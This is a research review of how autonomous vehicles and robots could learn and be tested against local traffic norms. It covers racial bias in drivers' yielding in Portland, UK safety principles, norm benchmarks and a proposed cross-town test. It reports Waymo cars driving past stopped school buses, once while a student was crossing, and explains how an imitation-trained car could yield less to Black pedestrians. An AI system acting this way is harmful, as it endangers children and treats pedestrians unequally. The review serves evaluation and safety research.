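The interviews don't show how common either view is, because the researchers found participants through their own contacts and referrals. Suryana and colleagues propose putting safety first and allowing limited, justified departures from the law when strict compliance would defeat other important values. In one of their scenarios, a car is stuck behind a cyclist on a road with double yellow lines, which it may not cross. The opposite lane is empty and the passenger has a meeting to get to. A company that programs its cars to cross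 the lines decides in advance for every such road, whereas a human driver who crosses them makes a single decision that a police officer or court may judge later.

### Who should decide when the rules change?

An engineer at a self-driving company told Tennant and colleagues that if the rules written for its cars turned out to be good, "why wouldn't we change the law to follow these rules?" In 2019, researchers writing with a self-driving company called for a "Digital Highway Code", a public set of traffic laws and conventions that a computer can read. It would specify when a car may mount the pavement, pass a broken traffic light or cross the centre line to get round an obstruction.

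Tennant and colleagues see some advantages in a digital code, which could, for example, make an exact minimum passing distance enforceable. But they expect it to make flexible rules rigid and to impose the same rules on places that differ. The Highway Code doesn't settle who goes first on a narrow street with cars parked on both sides. A digital code would have to, so its writers would be choosing between the two towns' rules.

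They therefore want a more democratic debate. They argue that governments in the twentieth century imposed car-friendly rules on everyone else, often with little discussion, and that today's discussion is being held in the language of technical standards. This is a strong argument for consulting the people who walk and cycle on a street as well as those who drive on it. But a public decision can also be unfair, since a majority may be content with a custom that mainly inconveniences a minority.

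### Drivers' treatment of Black pedestrians

*Racial Bias in Driver Yielding Behavior at Crosswalks* (Goddard, Kahn and Adkins, 2015) tested whether drivers in Portland, Oregon, yield equally to Black and White pedestrians. Three Black and three White men took turns crossing at a marked crosswalk on a two-lane, one-way street without traffic lights. They were all in their twenties, had similar heights and builds, and wore the same grey shirt and khaki trousers.

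In the experiment Goddard and colleagues reported in 2014, each man stepped up to the kerb as a group of cars approached, turned slightly towards them and waited until a driver clearly yielded. Observers out of the drivers' sight counted the cars that passed and timed the wait. The researchers analysed 88 crossings.

| | White pedestrians | Black pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| First car stopped | 55.6% | 48.8% |
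| Two or more cars passed | 22.2% | 45.2% |
| Average number of cars that passed | 0.98 | 2.02 |
| Average wait | 7.40 s | 9.79 s |

The difference for the first car could be due to chance, but the other three are statistically significant. Most of the gap arose after the first car had gone by. Judging by the percentages, when the first driver didn't stop, the next one stopped about half the time for a White pedestrian but only about one time in eight for a Black one. Goddard and colleagues suggest that drivers may have copied the car ahead or used it to justify not stopping.

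The drivers who passed weren't breaking the law, because Oregon requires a driver to stop only once the pedestrian has stepped into the crosswalk, and these men stayed on the kerb. The experiment therefore measured courtesy. It also used only six pedestrians at one crossing, so something else about one or two of the men could have affected the result.

A larger follow-up supports the finding only in part. In *Racial Bias in Drivers' Yielding Behavior at Crosswalks*, Kahn, McMahon and colleagues (2017) paid new pedestrians, including women, to cross at a different Portland junction before and after the city marked a crosswalk there. Before the change, a car stopped in only 19% of 319 trials, with no clear difference by race. Afterwards, a car stopped in 97% of 409 trials, but the first car stopped more often for White pedestrians (59%) than for Black ones (49%).

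But the number of cars that passed and the waiting time, which had differed in the first experiment, no longer differed significantly by race. The new difference was in where drivers stopped. The city had painted a line more than 10 feet before the junction, and drivers stopped past it for 71% of Black men, compared with 48% of White men. Only one Black woman completed the second stage, so the results are weak evidence about Black women. The experiments suggest that some Portland drivers treated Black pedestrians worse, but they don't reliably show how much worse or in what way.

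### How an imitator would reproduce the bias

Suppose a network learns to drive from recordings of the marked crosswalk in the follow-up, and the recordings show pedestrians' skin colour. Training rewards it for predicting what drivers did, so it will learn to stop for 59% of White pedestrians and 49% of Black ones.

The car could end up even more biased than the drivers. Many systems choose the most probable action instead of picking at random according to the probabilities. If race were the only difference between the pedestrians, such a car would stop for every White pedestrian, because 59% is more than half, and for no Black pedestrians, because 49% is less. Real scenes contain much more information, but a small difference in probability near 50% can still become a large difference in how the car treats people.

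Other training methods don't necessarily avoid this. Inverse reinforcement learning might infer that drivers care less about a Black pedestrian's delay and build that weight into the car. Self-play with a penalty for driving unlike people relies on human habits to settle choices that the reward leaves open, such as whether to yield to a pedestrian waiting at the kerb.

Designers could hide pedestrians' appearance from the part of the system that decides whether to yield. That would prevent it from basing the decision directly on appearance, but a network that receives location data could still learn to yield less in neighbourhoods where human drivers yield less. It would be safer to require the car to stop for anyone waiting at a marked crosswalk when it has room to do so. For human drivers, Goddard and colleagues similarly recommend signals that pedestrians can activate to make stopping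 compulsory.

Researchers could test a car for bias by running the same simulated scene repeatedly and changing only the pedestrian's skin colour. They would also need to compare how long people wait in different neighbourhoods, because the simulated test would miss a bias that depends on location.

### Britain's "careful and competent" driver

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government can authorise a self-driving vehicle only if it can travel "safely and legally". The Act also requires a statement of safety principles, which must aim for vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The government published a draft of the statement in June 2026 in its consultation *Automated vehicles* (2026).

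This standard is higher than that of the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or distracted. Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence wanted an even higher one. The government replied that nobody had defined a higher standard that it could measure, and that setting one would probably delay the vehicles and their benefits. One respondent also warned that people might drive more aggressively around cars that seemed too cautious.

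The first of the draft's ten principles is that vehicles should follow traffic law and the Highway Code. This could turn some of the Code's advice into a condition for authorisation, much as Tennant and colleagues expected. The fifth is that vehicles should behave in ways other road users understand. The two principles conflict over flashing the headlights to let someone through, which many British drivers understand but the Code rules out. A car could satisfy both by slowing down instead.

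Under the tenth principle, which deals with imitation, any human data used to show that a vehicle is safe should come from comparable places and from drivers who are sober, attentive and "follow traffic rules". That would exclude the drivers who passed people on zebra crossings in Olomouc, but not the drivers in Portland, who followed the rules and still appear to have treated people differently.

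The sixth principle is more relevant, since it requires that vehicles should avoid disproportionately increasing the risk to any group of road users. But the consultation's examples of groups are cyclists and pedestrians, and it is unclear whether waiting an extra two seconds at the kerb counts as a risk. Regulators could close this gap by asking companies to report how often their cars yield to different groups.

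The principles aren't final. The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, and the government plans to put a final version before Parliament in 2027, according to the insurance brokers' association BIBA (2026). In *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026), the transport technology association ITS UK supports the draft but asks for clear definitions, objective metrics and practical evidence requirements.

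### Robotaxis and school buses

American regulators have mostly acted after violations. The clearest case involves school buses, where the rule is written and local custom hardly matters. A driver behind a school bus with flashing red lights must wait until the lights go off, even if the road looks empty, whereas a driver at a stop sign may go once the way is clear.

Waymo's cars sometimes stopped for a school bus and then set off too soon, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. By late November 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 incidents and asked Waymo not to operate while children were being picked up and dropped off. In the email *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), NHTSA asked whether Waymo would comply and whether it had fixed the software.

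Waymo said it had finished updating the cars that November, and it filed a recall in December. On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked. The inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles, and most of the incidents happened after the update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). In one Austin incident, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing. The NTSB, the federal crash investigator, is separately investigating incidents in Austin in January 2026.

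Waymo says it has had no school-bus citations since March 2026, as St-Pierre (2026) reports in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*. That is encouraging, but schools were closed for part of that time, and a car can break the rule without getting a citation.

When a driverless car makes an illegal turn, police have no driver to ticket. California's Assembly Bill 1777, passed in 2024, lets them send a notice of noncompliance to the company instead, starting in July 2026. These notices could also help show whether "confidently assertive" driving leads to more violations.

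### Can a fleet change the local convention?

When an agent joins a town's traffic, other drivers also learn from how it drives. Suppose a company programs its cars to let the downhill car go first in a town where the uphill car normally does. The two rules are equally good, so a local driver who knew exactly what share of oncoming cars followed each rule would switch only once more than half followed the new one.

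Real drivers rely on what they have seen lately, which can make a convention easier to overturn. In an invented example, each local driver follows whichever rule they saw in most of their last five encounters, while the company's cars always follow the new rule. If the company's cars make up 15% of traffic, the new rule stops spreading once about 20% of all cars follow it. If they make up 20%, each driver who switches gives the others more examples, and eventually everybody follows the new rule.

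Centola and colleagues (2018) found a similar tipping point in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*. People in online groups earned money by agreeing with one partner after another on a name for a picture. After each group had settled on a name, the researchers introduced participants who always used a different one. These minorities usually failed to change the group's choice when small, but succeeded once they made up about a quarter of the group.

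Ashery and colleagues (2025) ran a naming game among language models in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*. The models settled on shared names although each remembered only its own recent rounds. Some groups consistently favoured particular names even when a model tested alone showed no preference. A committed minority could overturn a convention, and the size it needed depended on the model. Testing one self-driving car for bias may therefore not reveal which conventions a fleet will adopt.

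In these games, as on the narrow street, two strangers have to coordinate and several answers work equally well. But a mismatch in the game costs a little money, whereas on the road it can cause a crash, so drivers may slow down and look instead of trying out a new rule. Players in a naming game also get the same reward, while on the street one driver has to wait. And the players couldn't tell who belonged to the committed minority, whereas drivers can recognise a robotaxi, so they might use one rule with robotaxis and keep the old one for each other. A quarter is therefore a poor estimate of the share a fleet would need.

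Today's fleets are probably well below any such threshold. The vehicles in the American inquiry are nearly three-quarters of Waymo's vehicles, which implies a fleet of about 4,000. Waymo was operating in 15 US cities by August 2026, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026), so the average city has fewer than 300. Claims Journal mentions reports that Waymo plans to expand to 20,000 vehicles. Even at that size, robotaxis would be common only on certain streets, but one software update could change how all of them behave overnight.

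A robotaxi fleet can also reduce unfairness without changing anyone else's habits. In the first Portland experiment, about one more car passed a Black pedestrian than a White one before somebody stopped. If each driver decides independently, replacing 10% of the cars with robotaxis that always stop would shrink that gap by about a third, and replacing 25% would shrink it by about 60%. Goddard and colleagues suspect that drivers copy the car ahead, which could make the effect larger. Robotaxis that learned to yield exactly as Portland's drivers do would leave the gap unchanged.

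## How can compliance be compared across places?

Researchers can judge a robotaxi's compliance with local norms by three standards: what local people do, what they approve of, or what they expect others to approve of. The result depends on which standard they use. A robotaxi that yields exactly as Portland's drivers do meets the first standard, but it may make Black pedestrians wait longer than white pedestrians.

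Suppose 64% of drivers in a town stop at zebra crossings, as in the Olomouc observations. Suppose also that a survey finds that 55% of residents think it is wrong to drive on, and 90% expect most of their neighbours to think so. An agent that drives on 36% of the time would match local behaviour, but just over half of residents would disapprove, and almost all residents would expect their neighbours to disapprove.

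The three standards usually agree for a pure convention, such as which side of the road to use, but they differ when people are tempted to break a rule. In those cases, an agent should use local behaviour to predict what the next driver will do. People's expectations of one another are a better guide to how the agent itself should act, because they help determine whether anyone will object.

### Paying people to predict each other's answers

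*Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games* (Krupka and Weber, 2008) introduces a way to measure these expectations. Respondents read about a situation and rate each possible action on a scale from very socially inappropriate to very socially appropriate. The researchers pick one action and pay everyone whose rating of it matches the most common rating.

The payment gives people a reason to set their own opinion aside. Suppose a resident sees nothing wrong with driving past a waiting pedestrian. She thinks there is a 70% chance that most people will answer "very inappropriate" and a 5% chance that they will answer "very appropriate". With a $10 prize, she would earn $7 on average by predicting her neighbours' answer and 50 cents by giving her own opinion.

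Krupka and Weber tested the method on the dictator game, in which one person decides how much money to share with another. People's concern for both money and the norms the method had measured predicted how sharing changed between versions of the game. Most existing theories didn't explain those changes.

Drivers and pedestrians might disagree about what is appropriate, so the results may depend on who answers. In *Identifying social norms using coordination games*, Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton (2015) put the questions to people who divided a sum of money, people who received it and people with no stake, and all three groups described much the same norms. That is encouraging, but researchers would have to check it again for a street, where pedestrians risk injury and drivers risk only a delay.

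Respondents could also coordinate on the written rule instead of the local convention. British drivers might all rate flashing the headlights to let someone through as inappropriate, because they remember the Highway Code and expect others to remember it. Describing a specific encounter, with the speeds and the width of the gap, would probably help. The researchers also have to choose whose answers count as a match. If they paid Pittsburgh drivers for matching a national sample, the drivers would have a reason to rate the Pittsburgh left as most Americans would.

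### Staging the same encounter many times

Once researchers know the local norm, they can test an agent against it. In *A Protocol for Validating Social Navigation Policies*, Pirk, Lee and colleagues (2022) had a person and a robot meet head-on, at a blind corner, in a narrow doorway and where two paths cross. In one version of the crossing, the person kept walking and the robot was supposed to stop. In the other, both stopped and the person waved the robot on. At the doorway, whoever arrived first was supposed to go first.

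Each run took less than a minute. The person then rated four or five statements, such as "The robot made room for me to enter or exit", from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

These ratings can differ widely between robots. In the head-on meeting, an ordinary planner averaged 2.2, while a version that had also learned from 300 demonstrations averaged 4.3. Ratings varied much less between raters, with three people's averages for the same encounter being 2.5, 2.7 and 2.8. Participants also noticed things an onlooker might miss. At the blind corner, the robot once drove onto somebody's foot, which was hardly visible from outside but led to very poor ratings.

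All of this happened in one building, and Pirk and colleagues told participants in the head-on meeting that the robot should yield. A high rating therefore means the robot followed the researchers' rule. In places where people leaving a room go first, a robot that followed this custom could lose points at the doorway. A robot that always yielded would do well on most of the statements, because it is supposed to go first only when the person waves it on or it reaches the doorway first.

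Researchers could adapt the protocol by keeping the doorway, starting positions and speeds the same everywhere, and asking residents of each place who should go first.

### Eight principles and many measurements

*Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* (Francis, Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues, 2023) lists eight principles for robots that move among people: safety, comfort, legibility, politeness, following social norms, understanding others, taking the initiative, and suiting the context. Context determines how much weight the other seven deserve. A hospital robot bringing an emergency drug to a doctor, for example, can be less polite than usual. Culture is part of the context, but the principles don't specify what politeness requires in a particular town.

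Francis and colleagues consider the best evidence to be ratings from people who met the robot, although these are expensive to collect and depend on culture and familiarity with robots. Some researchers told them about robots that reliably avoided the development team but then collided with visitors, probably because the developers had learned to keep their distance without realising it. Similarly, people in a city that has had delivery robots for years might rate a robot more highly than people in a city that has just received its first, even if both cities have the same norms.

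Measurements a computer can calculate are cheaper and easier to repeat. The recommended list includes collisions, time to reach the goal, path length and the closest distance to a person, but no measurement on it shows whose turn it was. A robot that went through a doorway ahead of someone who had arrived first could score very well, because it would finish sooner, take a short path and hit nobody.

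Some measurements also need local settings. One is the share of a journey a robot spends within a chosen distance of a person, often 0.5 metres. If researchers used that distance everywhere, a robot in a packed station would score as ruder than one on a quiet campus, even if nobody in the station minded. Francis and colleagues advise researchers to choose settings that suit the context and report them.

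### Waymo's realism score

Designers of simulated traffic face a similar problem because they need artificial drivers that behave like real ones. Waymo's *Sim Agents* challenge gives a program one second of recorded traffic and has it produce 32 versions of what everyone does next. The program scores well if its versions give the real outcome a high probability. For example, if the recorded driver yielded on a narrow street and yields in 24 of the 32 versions, the program has given yielding a probability of 75%.

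The score compares quantities such as time to collision and, since 2025, traffic-light violations, but it doesn't count yielding directly. SMART-R1 has the top score, 78.58, on Wizwand's unofficial list, *Motion Simulation on Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge 2025*. That entry dates from September 2025, and the best entries from January 2026 score almost the same. Waymo's *Challenges* page lists no formal contest for 2026, but the leaderboards are still open.

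In *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy*, Cornelisse uses this score to examine whether a single number can meaningfully reflect how human-like a driving program is. There is particular reason to doubt this for priority, because if disputes over who goes first make up 2% of the scenes, a program whose score on them fell from 80 to 40 would lose only 0.8 points overall. The score also takes recorded behaviour as the standard, so a program would be scored as less realistic for stopping at zebra crossings where local drivers don't.

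### Tests of what models know about norms

Other tests measure whether a model knows a norm, as TaarofBench does for Persian politeness. *NormAd* (2024) gives language models different amounts of context: none, the country, the country and a relevant value, or the rule itself. It reports F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall. Llama 2 70B scored 0.47 without context, 0.17 with the country and 0.62 with the rule. A version of OLMo 7B scored 0.40, 0.46 and 0.74 in the same conditions. Newer models may be better at connecting a country with its customs, but a country's name would still not be enough to tell apart two neighbouring towns with opposite rules.

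*EgoNormia* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 1,853 questions about first-person videos. For each question, the model chooses the most appropriate next action from five options, and then the best reason for it. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, got both right 53.7% of the time, compared with 92.4% for people. In a sample of errors, over 70% came from faulty reasoning about norms and less than 25% from misperceiving the scene.

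*EgoGapBench* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports newer results on the same benchmark. Gemini 3 Flash chose the right action in 66.9% of 543 selected questions. This may overstate progress, because the selected questions seem easier. GPT-4o scored 56.7% on them, against 45.1% for choosing the action on the full set.

Jung and colleagues then replaced the option "none of the above" with something another person in the video was doing. Gemini's score fell to 32.4%, and the model picked the new option more than half the time. When the replacement was an action from a random video, the score fell only to 62.6%. A model with this weakness could be dangerous on a narrow street, where copying the other driver means both go or both wait.

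They also built their own test, in which copying another person is always wrong. GPT-5.4 scored 66.1%, and one person who answered a sample of the questions scored 94.5%. The model scored 94.3% when it only had to watch or wait, but 50.9% when it had to act. An agent like this might be better at yielding than at recognising its turn.

In Rezaei and colleagues' test, two people checked each answer and the researchers settled any disagreements. Each question therefore has one correct answer, so the score can't show whether residents of two places would choose differently. *NoRA* (2026) also scores the facts and reasons behind a model's choice. *NormAct* (2026) places agents in simulated scenes with unstated norms, and warns that the kinds of norm it covers are not culturally universal.

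### Learning a rule that nobody has written down

A model can do well on such tests by remembering common customs, which doesn't help when the local rule is new to it. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses 50 invented, arbitrary rules. One might ban people from part of a café, and another might require a queue to form a zigzag. A newcomer moves around a grid with several other agents, and a red X briefly marks anyone who breaks the rule. After 200 steps, the newcomer has to complete new errands without breaking the rule, both in the same layout and in unfamiliar ones.

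| Newcomer | Same layout | New layout | Queue rules only, same layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% | 66.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% | 20.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% | 37.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the rule | 90.7% | 88.7% | 91.7% |
| Best person for each rule | 88.0% | 88.0% | 88.0% |

The models struggled mainly to discover the rule, since GPT-5.6 Sol usually followed it once told. The human scores cover 25 of the rules and use the best of about four people for each, so an average person would score lower.

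The models learned mostly from their own violations. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol kept a wrong rule while other agents made 173 unpenalised moves that contradicted it, and revised the rule only when it was penalised itself. Most people in the study said they had learned at least partly by watching others. Li and colleagues acknowledge that real communities are harder to learn from, because norms change and feedback can be unclear. In Milgram's queue study, about half the intrusions drew no reaction.

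### ACME: eight sites in five countries

None of these tests compares real places. Marpally, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ACME*, made the most ambitious attempt to collect data for such a comparison. They recorded robots and pedestrians at eight sites in Singapore, Japan, the United States, Spain and Germany, gathering 29.35 hours of data from the robots and 43.5 hours of pedestrian tracking from overhead cameras, which they used everywhere except Spain. People controlled the robots, so the recordings show how an operator gets a robot through a crowd, not how well a robot does it alone.

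The tracking shows some local differences in which side people pass on. Whenever two moving people came within 4 metres of each other, the researchers recorded their positions at the closest point. People mostly passed on the right in Germany and the United States. In Singapore and at Miraikan, a science museum in Tokyo, they tended to pass on the left, but less so in narrow corridors. Crowding may explain part of this, because people in busy places often followed the person in front. The measure also mixes head-on meetings with overtaking and following, and separating them might show the local habit more clearly.

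Walking speeds varied between sites but were similar across layouts at the same site. Marpally and colleagues conclude that culture and the general character of a place matter more than layout. But visitors to Miraikan stop to look at exhibits, and the Bonn team recorded only outdoors, so neither site's speed is good evidence about national culture.

The other seven sites are all university campuses. This makes them easier to compare, but it leaves out many of the people a robot would meet in a city, such as children and older residents.

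The type of robot also varies by site. The abstract lists seven types, while the text describes five that look different. Singapore's robot was a mechanical dog no more than 40 cm tall, while the Spanish one was 133 cm tall. The Singapore operators used the warning "Attention, robot here" in a wider range of conditions, which Marpally and colleagues link to the robot being harder to see. Someone who didn't know the robot's height might have attributed the difference to local custom.

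Some comparisons come closer to keeping the robot constant. The teams in Pittsburgh and at both Japanese sites used suitcase-shaped robots, and the teams in Singapore and Bonn used similar robot dogs. Comparing the three American sites could also show how much behaviour varies within one country.

### Does ACME's benchmark compare the sites?

Marpally and colleagues tested five models that predict where pedestrians will walk over the next 4.8 seconds. The newest, MoFlow, had an average error of 0.21 metres on the older datasets used to train it and 0.31 metres on ACME, or 0.54 metres counting only people who were moving. The ACME figures combine all the sites with overhead cameras, so they don't show whether the model did worse in Singapore than in Bonn. The results for two robot navigation models combine the sites in the same way.

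The scoring could also hide a model's failure to learn a local convention. Each model made 20 predictions per person, and only the closest one counted. If someone passes on the left, a model that made ten predictions for each side can score as well as one that had learned that people there keep left. To test whether a model has learned the convention, researchers would need to score the probability it assigned to the correct side and report results for each site separately.

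Combining results from different places can hide large errors in each one. In an invented example, local drivers yield in 85% of encounters in town A and 40% in town B, which averages 62.5% if both towns have the same number of encounters. An agent that yields 62% of the time in both towns is within half a percentage point of that average. But it yields 23 points too rarely in A, where it will seem pushy, and 22 points too often in B, where it will seem timid.

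| Agent | Yields in A | Yields in B | Combined error | Average local error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same in both towns | 62% | 62% | 0.5 points | 22.5 points |
| Towns swapped | 40% | 85% | 0 points | 45 points |
| Close to local practice | 80% | 38% | 3.5 points | 3.5 points |

The agent that follows each town's convention in the other town gets a perfect combined score, while the agent that best follows the local conventions gets the worst.

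An agent can match the local yielding rate and still yield in the wrong encounters. An agent that yielded in a random 85% of encounters in A would make the same choice as a local driver only 74.5% of the time (0.85² + 0.15²). Researchers should therefore check whether the agent yielded to the right person in each encounter.

### A proposed test

Together, these sources suggest a better test, though none of them reports running it. Researchers would tune a separate agent for each town, then test every agent in every town. The table gives invented figures for how often residents judged each agent's behavior appropriate.

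| | Tested in A | Tested in B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent tuned to A | 90% | 60% |
| Agent tuned to B | 70% | 80% |

The benefit of local tuning is the average score at home minus the average score away:

(90 + 80)/2 − (60 + 70)/2 = 20 points

The difference would still be 20 if residents of A were more generous and gave both agents 10 more points, or if one agent were better everywhere. A difference near zero would mean that tuning had taught the agents little about local priority, however well they drove. The same comparison could test self-play agents that use human data from different cities, or the German driving model with weights refitted for China.

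A comparison between towns would need matching streets. In Munich, the share of drivers who slowed for pedestrians varied by 73 percentage points between types of crossing, which could easily hide a 20-point difference between towns. Researchers could test drivers from both towns on the same narrow street in a driving simulator, or stage robot encounters in doorways of the same width. They would then need to repeat some tests on real streets, because people may take more risks in a simulator.

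In each test, the agent should meet a local person who can react to it. Simulated partners would be cheaper, but they might all follow the same wrong convention if researchers trained them on too little local data. Replayed recordings are useful for catching obvious faults before anyone meets the agent.

Residents could judge video clips of the encounters using Krupka and Weber's method, earning money when their ratings match those of other people from their town. Both drivers and pedestrians should take part. The raters should also judge clips of local people in the same situations, ideally without knowing which driver was the agent. If residents approve of only 80% of what local drivers do, an agent with 80% approval is doing as well as a local driver.

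Researchers need to score collisions, near misses and hard braking separately from social ratings. Otherwise, high social ratings could offset a dangerous habit in an agent's overall score, especially in a town where people approve of the habit. Researchers could set a safety limit first and compare social ratings only among agents that meet it.

The test would also need enough encounters. With 100 encounters in a town, an observed yielding rate of 62% has a margin of error of about 10 points either way, and with 400 the margin is about 5. That is enough to detect the errors in the example above, but not a difference of 2 or 3 points. Only encounters where someone has to give way count, so routine driving wouldn't help.

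Finally, researchers should keep at least one town out of the tuning. An agent could watch 20 encounters there, take the test, then watch 20 more and take it again, which would show how quickly it learns an unfamiliar rule. Researchers should also count every mistake it makes while learning. The models in NormGym learned mainly by breaking rules, which a driverless car can't safely do in traffic.
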